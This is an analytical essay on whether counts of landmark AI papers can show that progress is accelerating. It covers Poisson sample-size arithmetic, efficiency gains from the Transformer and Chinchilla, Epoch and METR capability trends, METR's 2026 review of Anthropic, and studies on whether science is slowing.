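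It is unclear which way the missing people would move a forecast. Staff at leading companies may expect faster progress because they have seen systems that outsiders haven't. They may also be too optimistic, since people who expect rapid progress are more likely to take those jobs, and many own shares in their employers.

Survey organisers could invite company researchers separately and weight the answers by employer. This could recover some of the information that papers no longer contain, because researchers can often say when they expect a milestone without revealing the method that makes them expect it. But companies would have to let their staff answer, and outsiders couldn't check what the forecasts were based on.

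## Can a history of landmark papers show whether AI progress is speeding up?

The rate at which landmark results appear can rarely show whether AI progress is speeding up, because there are few landmarks and a change in how research is recorded looks just like a change in the research itself. A measure based only on the publication record would be useful, since survey forecasts depend heavily on who answers.

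### One count, two unknowns

Suppose a field produces landmark results at a true rate of λ (the Greek letter lambda) per year, and a list catches each one with probability *p*. The number we should expect on the list for that year is

expected count = λ × *p*

If the number of landmark papers on the list doubles, the rate of major advances may have doubled, the share of advances that the list includes may have risen from 40% to 80%, or both may have risen by about 41%. The count alone can't distinguish these cases. Citation lag, stricter thresholds and company secrecy all lower the share included for recent years, while less thorough searching lowers it for early ones.

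A longer list gives a better estimate of λ × *p* but still can't separate λ from *p*. Bau Lab's reading list has 22 entries for the 69 years up to 2011 and 29 for the 14 years after that. The number of entries per year rose 6.5-fold, which is too much to plausibly be chance. But the list is for people who want to understand deep learning today, so it would favor recent work even if λ had never changed.

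To learn about the true rate, λ, a historian needs evidence from outside the list about its coverage, *p*. A rough limit on how much coverage rose can be enough. For example, if the count doubled and coverage rose by no more than half, the true rate rose by at least a third.

Another option is to estimate the total number of landmarks by comparing two lists. Suppose one list has 40 landmarks from a decade, a second has 30, and 20 appear on both. The first list includes two-thirds of the second list's landmarks. If it also includes about two-thirds of all the decade's landmarks, there were about 60 in all. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way.

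The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, which is doubtful because their compilers read the same textbooks and admire the same papers. The overlap will therefore be too large and the estimate of 60 too low. It may still be reasonable to compare the estimates for two decades if the bias is about the same in both.

### How many landmarks it would take

Even with constant coverage, chance makes small counts hard to interpret. In the simplest model, landmarks occur independently at a steady average rate, so their counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A field that averages nine landmarks every five years would often produce six or twelve.

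Say a historian finds four landmarks in one five-year period and eight in the next. If the rate hadn't changed, each of the 12 would be equally likely to fall in either period, like a coin toss. The chance of getting at least eight in the second period is

(495 + 220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 0.19

This is the one-sided p-value, and it is well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the rate runs from a fall of nearly half to a ninefold rise, so these 12 landmarks are very weak evidence about whether progress is speeding up.

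The test is also weak at finding real changes. With 12 landmarks, at least 10 would have to fall in the second period to give a p-value below 0.05. If the rate had doubled, this would happen only about 18% of the time.

To find how many landmarks are enough, let *s* be the share that we expect in the second period. It is 1/2 if nothing changed and 2/3 if the rate doubled. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the one-sided 5% level, the total across both periods must be about

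*n* = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*s*(1 − *s*))) / (*s* − 0.5)]²

| True change in the rate | Landmarks needed in both periods together |
|---|---|
| 25% faster | 499 |
| 50% faster | 153 |
| Doubled | 54 |
| Tripled | 23 |

If the rate doubled, the 54 would typically split into 18 from the first period and 36 from the second. The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation gives about 58. The earlier table of famous results has 20 entries over 40 years, and Bau Lab's list has 51 over more than 80. Both have too few entries to reliably show a doubling from one five-year period to the next.

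Landmark papers are also less independent than a Poisson model requires, because one breakthrough often leads to several others, as the Transformer led to BERT and the GPT models. Stanford HAI counted 49, 55, 37, 68 and 50 notable models in the years 2016 to 2020. The variance of these counts is about 2.4 times their mean, whereas in a Poisson process the two would be roughly equal. If landmark papers are just as uneven, detecting a doubling would take about 130 of them instead of 54.

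Choosing the periods after looking at the list makes false alarms more common. If the rate never changed, a historian who tries every possible dividing year and reports the most striking one will still find a speed-up far more than 5% of the time.

Loosening the selection rule, for example from 5,000 citations to 1,000, could easily produce a list with hundreds of entries. The larger sample would improve the statistics, but the added papers would be more ordinary and less interesting to a historian.

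### Landmarks of very different sizes

A count also gives every landmark the same weight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading this can be for language models. It estimates how much less computing power each innovation needs to reach a given level of performance. A method that needs a tenth of the computing power is a tenfold gain.

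They trained small Transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same score. They also trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes to see whether the gap between them grew with scale. For a few methods that they couldn't test well, they used published estimates.

Most individual changes gave less than a twofold gain. The move from LSTMs to Transformers gave a gain of about 352-fold when extrapolated to 2023 training budgets. The Chinchilla paper's advice on how to divide a budget between a larger model and more training text gave another 3.7-fold gain, and all the other changes together gave about 2.6-fold.

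These gains multiply, so it is natural to compare their logarithms. The Transformer accounts for 72% of the total logarithmic gain and Chinchilla for about 16%.

Suppose one five-year period has a single landmark with a 352-fold efficiency gain, and the next has eight landmarks that each double efficiency. The number of landmarks rises from one to eight, but the total gain falls from 352-fold to 256-fold. In practice, the eight would probably give less than that, because improvements overlap. Gundlach and colleagues combined several changes, including the move away from LSTMs, and measured a 7.9-fold gain on small models, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

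### Do the gains match the famous papers?

The two largest sources of efficiency, the Transformer and Chinchilla, are both in the earlier table of 20 famous results. The Transformer paper, the largest source, is also the most cited in the earlier tally.

Below the top, a paper's fame is much less closely related to the efficiency it added. Adam, an optimiser, won a test-of-time award, but the choice of optimiser gave less than a twofold gain. The Transformer's gain was more than eight times as large on a logarithmic scale. The table includes no paper on better selection of training data, which may have given up to a threefold gain, though Gundlach and colleagues consider that figure highly uncertain.

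"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) is deservedly famous, but it recommended too little training text for large models. Chinchilla's 3.7-fold gain comes from correcting that advice, and a count of landmark papers includes both the original and the correction. The gain is that large only if developers had followed the original advice, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

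Publication dates match the timing of progress even less well. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run, from about 8 times for a modest target score to 29 times for a harder one and roughly 77 times at the training budgets of 2017. The estimate of 352 times, from a slightly different comparison, applies to 2023. A timeline puts the Transformer's whole benefit in 2017, but much of it arrived over the next six years as companies spent more on training. Progress could therefore continue, or even speed up, in years with no new landmark paper.

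These figures are rough. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than current models have, so the figures for 2023 require a very long extrapolation. Their total is a gain of 3,360 times, whereas a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues put the gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000 times. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from data, from errors in the extrapolation or from many small improvements that never became famous.

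Efficiency is also only one kind of progress. Some methods make training more stable, and others make a model follow instructions better without making it cheaper to train. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 don't appear in the accounting because it covers only language models.

Even a precise measure of efficiency depends on the baseline. For one sequence of ever larger Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency grew by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but did not grow relative to ordinary Transformers. Every model in the sequence used the same twofold improvement. Someone who measures progress against the LSTM could therefore report rapid gains every year even if nobody had a new idea.

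### Notable models fell while capabilities rose

Epoch AI's notable models provide a larger count to compare with other measures. In Stanford HAI's chart, the yearly total rose unevenly from 33 models in 2014 to 78 in 2021, peaked in 2023, and fell in both 2024 and 2025.

Two measures of capability cover the same recent years. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The table shows the highest index score for each year in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and METR's task-length estimates as reported by Understanding AI.

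| Year | Notable models | Best index score | Task length for a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 118.6 (GPT-3.5) | 30 seconds (GPT-3.5) |
| 2023 | 119 | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 4 minutes (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 98 | 142.3 (o1) | 40 minutes (o1) |
| 2025 | 95 | 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | about 6 hours (GPT-5.2) |

From 2023 to 2025, the number of notable models fell by 20%, while the best index score rose by 28 points and the task length grew about 90-fold. Anyone judging the pace of progress by the number of models would have wrongly concluded that progress was slowing.

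The fall in notable models from 119 to 98 is weak evidence that progress is slowing. If the totals were Poisson counts, a change this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time, and the real totals vary more than Poisson counts do. Past totals also keep changing as Epoch AI adds models. Even if the fall is real, progress may not have slowed, because a few companies making large advances would produce few entries.

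The capability measures suggest that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best index score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. METR's task lengths show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, starting in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more carefully, using four measures of AI capabilities. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier scores on each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date, and checked how well each predicted the later ones. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, usually described the scores best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started higher and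 improved two to three times as fast.

The exception was WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use other tools. It showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming. Developers can train models in these areas by trial and error because a computer can check the answers, so other abilities may have sped up less.

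### How reliable are the capability measures?

Estimates of how fast task lengths are growing differ, but they all show growth speeding up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the historical doubling time at about 210 days, falling to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A reading of METR's January 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons*, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

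But a tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

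This correction makes the recent acceleration look larger. The leading models took 21 months to go from 4 to 40 minutes, mostly within the easy range. They then took about 12 months to go from 40 minutes to 6 hours, a similar multiple in a harder range.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The task lengths were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

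The most serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published for their internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict.

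METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. The rest of its title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

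Benchmarks can exaggerate how much useful work AI systems do, which weakens claims about how capable the systems are and perhaps about exactly how fast they are improving. But the count of notable models is still a poor measure of progress, because it fell during years when systems clearly became more capable.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a recent speed-up comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

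METR's estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with the research explains about 80% of the current acceleration.

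Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on some important points, although the benchmark estimate doesn't depend on the redacted material alone.

A history of landmark papers would show almost nothing about AI progress in late 2025 and 2026. Few papers from that period have had time to become highly cited, and Anthropic wants to keep the methods behind the speed-up secret.

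Even a complete list of public models might not show the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at released models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and continued at its old rate before and after. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

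Later public results are consistent with fast progress, but they are hard to compare with earlier ones. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 on the Epoch index in November 2026, 20 points above the best score in the table for 2025. However, Epoch AI has moved the index to a new statistical method, described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), which could account for some of the difference. Drawing a trend from only one version's scores would avoid this problem.

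### Is science slowing down?

Economists and sociologists have argued for years about whether science as a whole is slowing down. Three studies dominate that debate. Each measures something different, and none directly counts important discoveries.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measures research productivity, defined as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers. In its best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Productivity therefore fell by more than 90% while progress stayed steady. A count of landmark papers would miss such a decline because it doesn't measure research effort.

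The distinction between progress and productivity also matters for the speed-up at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what it would take for AI to double the overall pace of progress. Capabilities depend on both computing power and methods. If computing power doesn't grow faster, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Developing new methods takes both experiments and researchers' work. If the two matter about equally, the amount of work has to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times.

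Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. If that is right, ten times the work now produces twice the progress, so each unit of work achieves about a fifth of what it used to. Ideas can get harder to find while progress speeds up, as long as the supply of work grows fast enough. The estimate comes from a simple model with assumed inputs, although Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times.

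Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked at the size of fields instead. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers and found that as a field publishes more papers each year, a growing share of citations goes to papers that are already famous, and new papers are less likely to become famous. They suggest that overloaded readers fall back on well-known work, and that new ideas arrive too quickly for any one of them to get sustained attention.

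Machine learning should be a prime example because its conferences are enormous. If Chu and Evans are right, citation-based lists will contain fewer and fewer recent landmarks as the field grows, even if good ideas are as common as ever. In the counting model, this growth lowers *p*.

But growth in the field could also lower λ if good ideas go unnoticed. The history of language models is consistent with either effect. The Transformer replaced the LSTM within a few years while the field was growing very quickly, which does not look like stagnation. But it has since remained the standard design for nearly a decade.

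Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, used an index of how far a paper displaces the work it builds on. It divides later papers into those that cite only the new paper (F), those that cite both it and its references (B), and those that cite only the references (R):

disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper scores 1 if every later paper in the count cites it but none of its references, and −1 if every later paper cites it and at least one of its references. Later papers that cite only the references move the score towards zero. Park and colleagues applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and found that average scores had fallen steeply since the middle of the twentieth century.

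Holst and colleagues (2024) replied that the result comes largely from missing data. If a database has no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and the formula gives the paper the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. These gaps are more common for older papers, so old science looks more disruptive than it was. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers with no recorded references, most of the decline disappeared.

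Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains even after removing those papers. The dispute is now largely about the size of the decline. The objection still seems serious, because a formula that assigns its highest score when data are missing is a poor basis for comparing 1950 with 2010. Longer reference lists may also lower the scores of recent papers, since they give later authors more chances to cite a predecessor.

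These errors are especially likely in machine learning. Many early papers appeared in conference proceedings and technical reports, which databases cover less well than journals, and recent papers often exist in several versions, which splits their citations. A decline in disruption scores from the 1980s to the 2020s could easily be caused by these problems in the data.

Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed fairly constant, even though average disruptiveness fell. This number is more relevant to landmark histories than the average, which can fall simply because researchers publish many more ordinary papers. A constant number of landmarks per year would mean that λ hadn't changed, which is evidence against both a slowdown and a speed-up.

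### What landmark histories do well

The best argument for landmark histories is that they can answer questions other than how fast the field is moving, such as the order in which ideas appeared. Missing entries can't reverse the order of the ones that are present, so a list with 30% coverage can still correctly show that the LSTM came before the Transformer and that GPT-2 came before the scaling laws. The dates need to be right to within a year or so, which is much easier to achieve than complete coverage.

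Knowing the order also helps explain the curves. Epoch's index shows that progress sped up in 2024, but not why. On a list of landmarks, reasoning models appear at about that time, and DeepSeek's R1 paper explains how one company trained such a model by trial and error. The timing gives researchers a possible cause to investigate, but it doesn't prove that reasoning models caused the speed-up, since developers were also spending more on this kind of training and letting models compute for longer.

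Long gaps can be informative too. If landmarks arrive at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none for *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). The earlier table has 20 results in about 40 years, or one every two years, but none between LeNet in 1998 and AlexNet in 2012. At a steady rate, a particular 14-year period would have about a one in a thousand chance of being empty. The gap is less surprising because it was chosen as the longest after seeing the list, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

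That gap reflects the history of neural networks, which were out of favor for much of the period. Meanwhile, researchers were making important advances with other methods, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision rules. The table omits these advances because it contains only neural networks. A historian should therefore check what a list was meant to cover before treating a gap in it as a slump.

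The time between an idea and its success is a more robust measure, because it doesn't depend on how many other papers are on the list. Backpropagation became well known in 1986, and AlexNet, which depended on it, won the ImageNet contest 26 years later, in 2012. This delay suggests that it can take decades before there is enough data and computing power for a method to succeed, so the number of new ideas in one decade may be a poor guide to the progress people see in that decade.

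Histories of landmark papers are most useful for periods without benchmarks. The Epoch index goes back only to December 2021, METR's trend to 2019, and efficiency estimates for image recognition and language models to 2012. For the five decades before that, historians have only scattered measurements, such as the ratings of chess programs, and the record of what researchers achieved.
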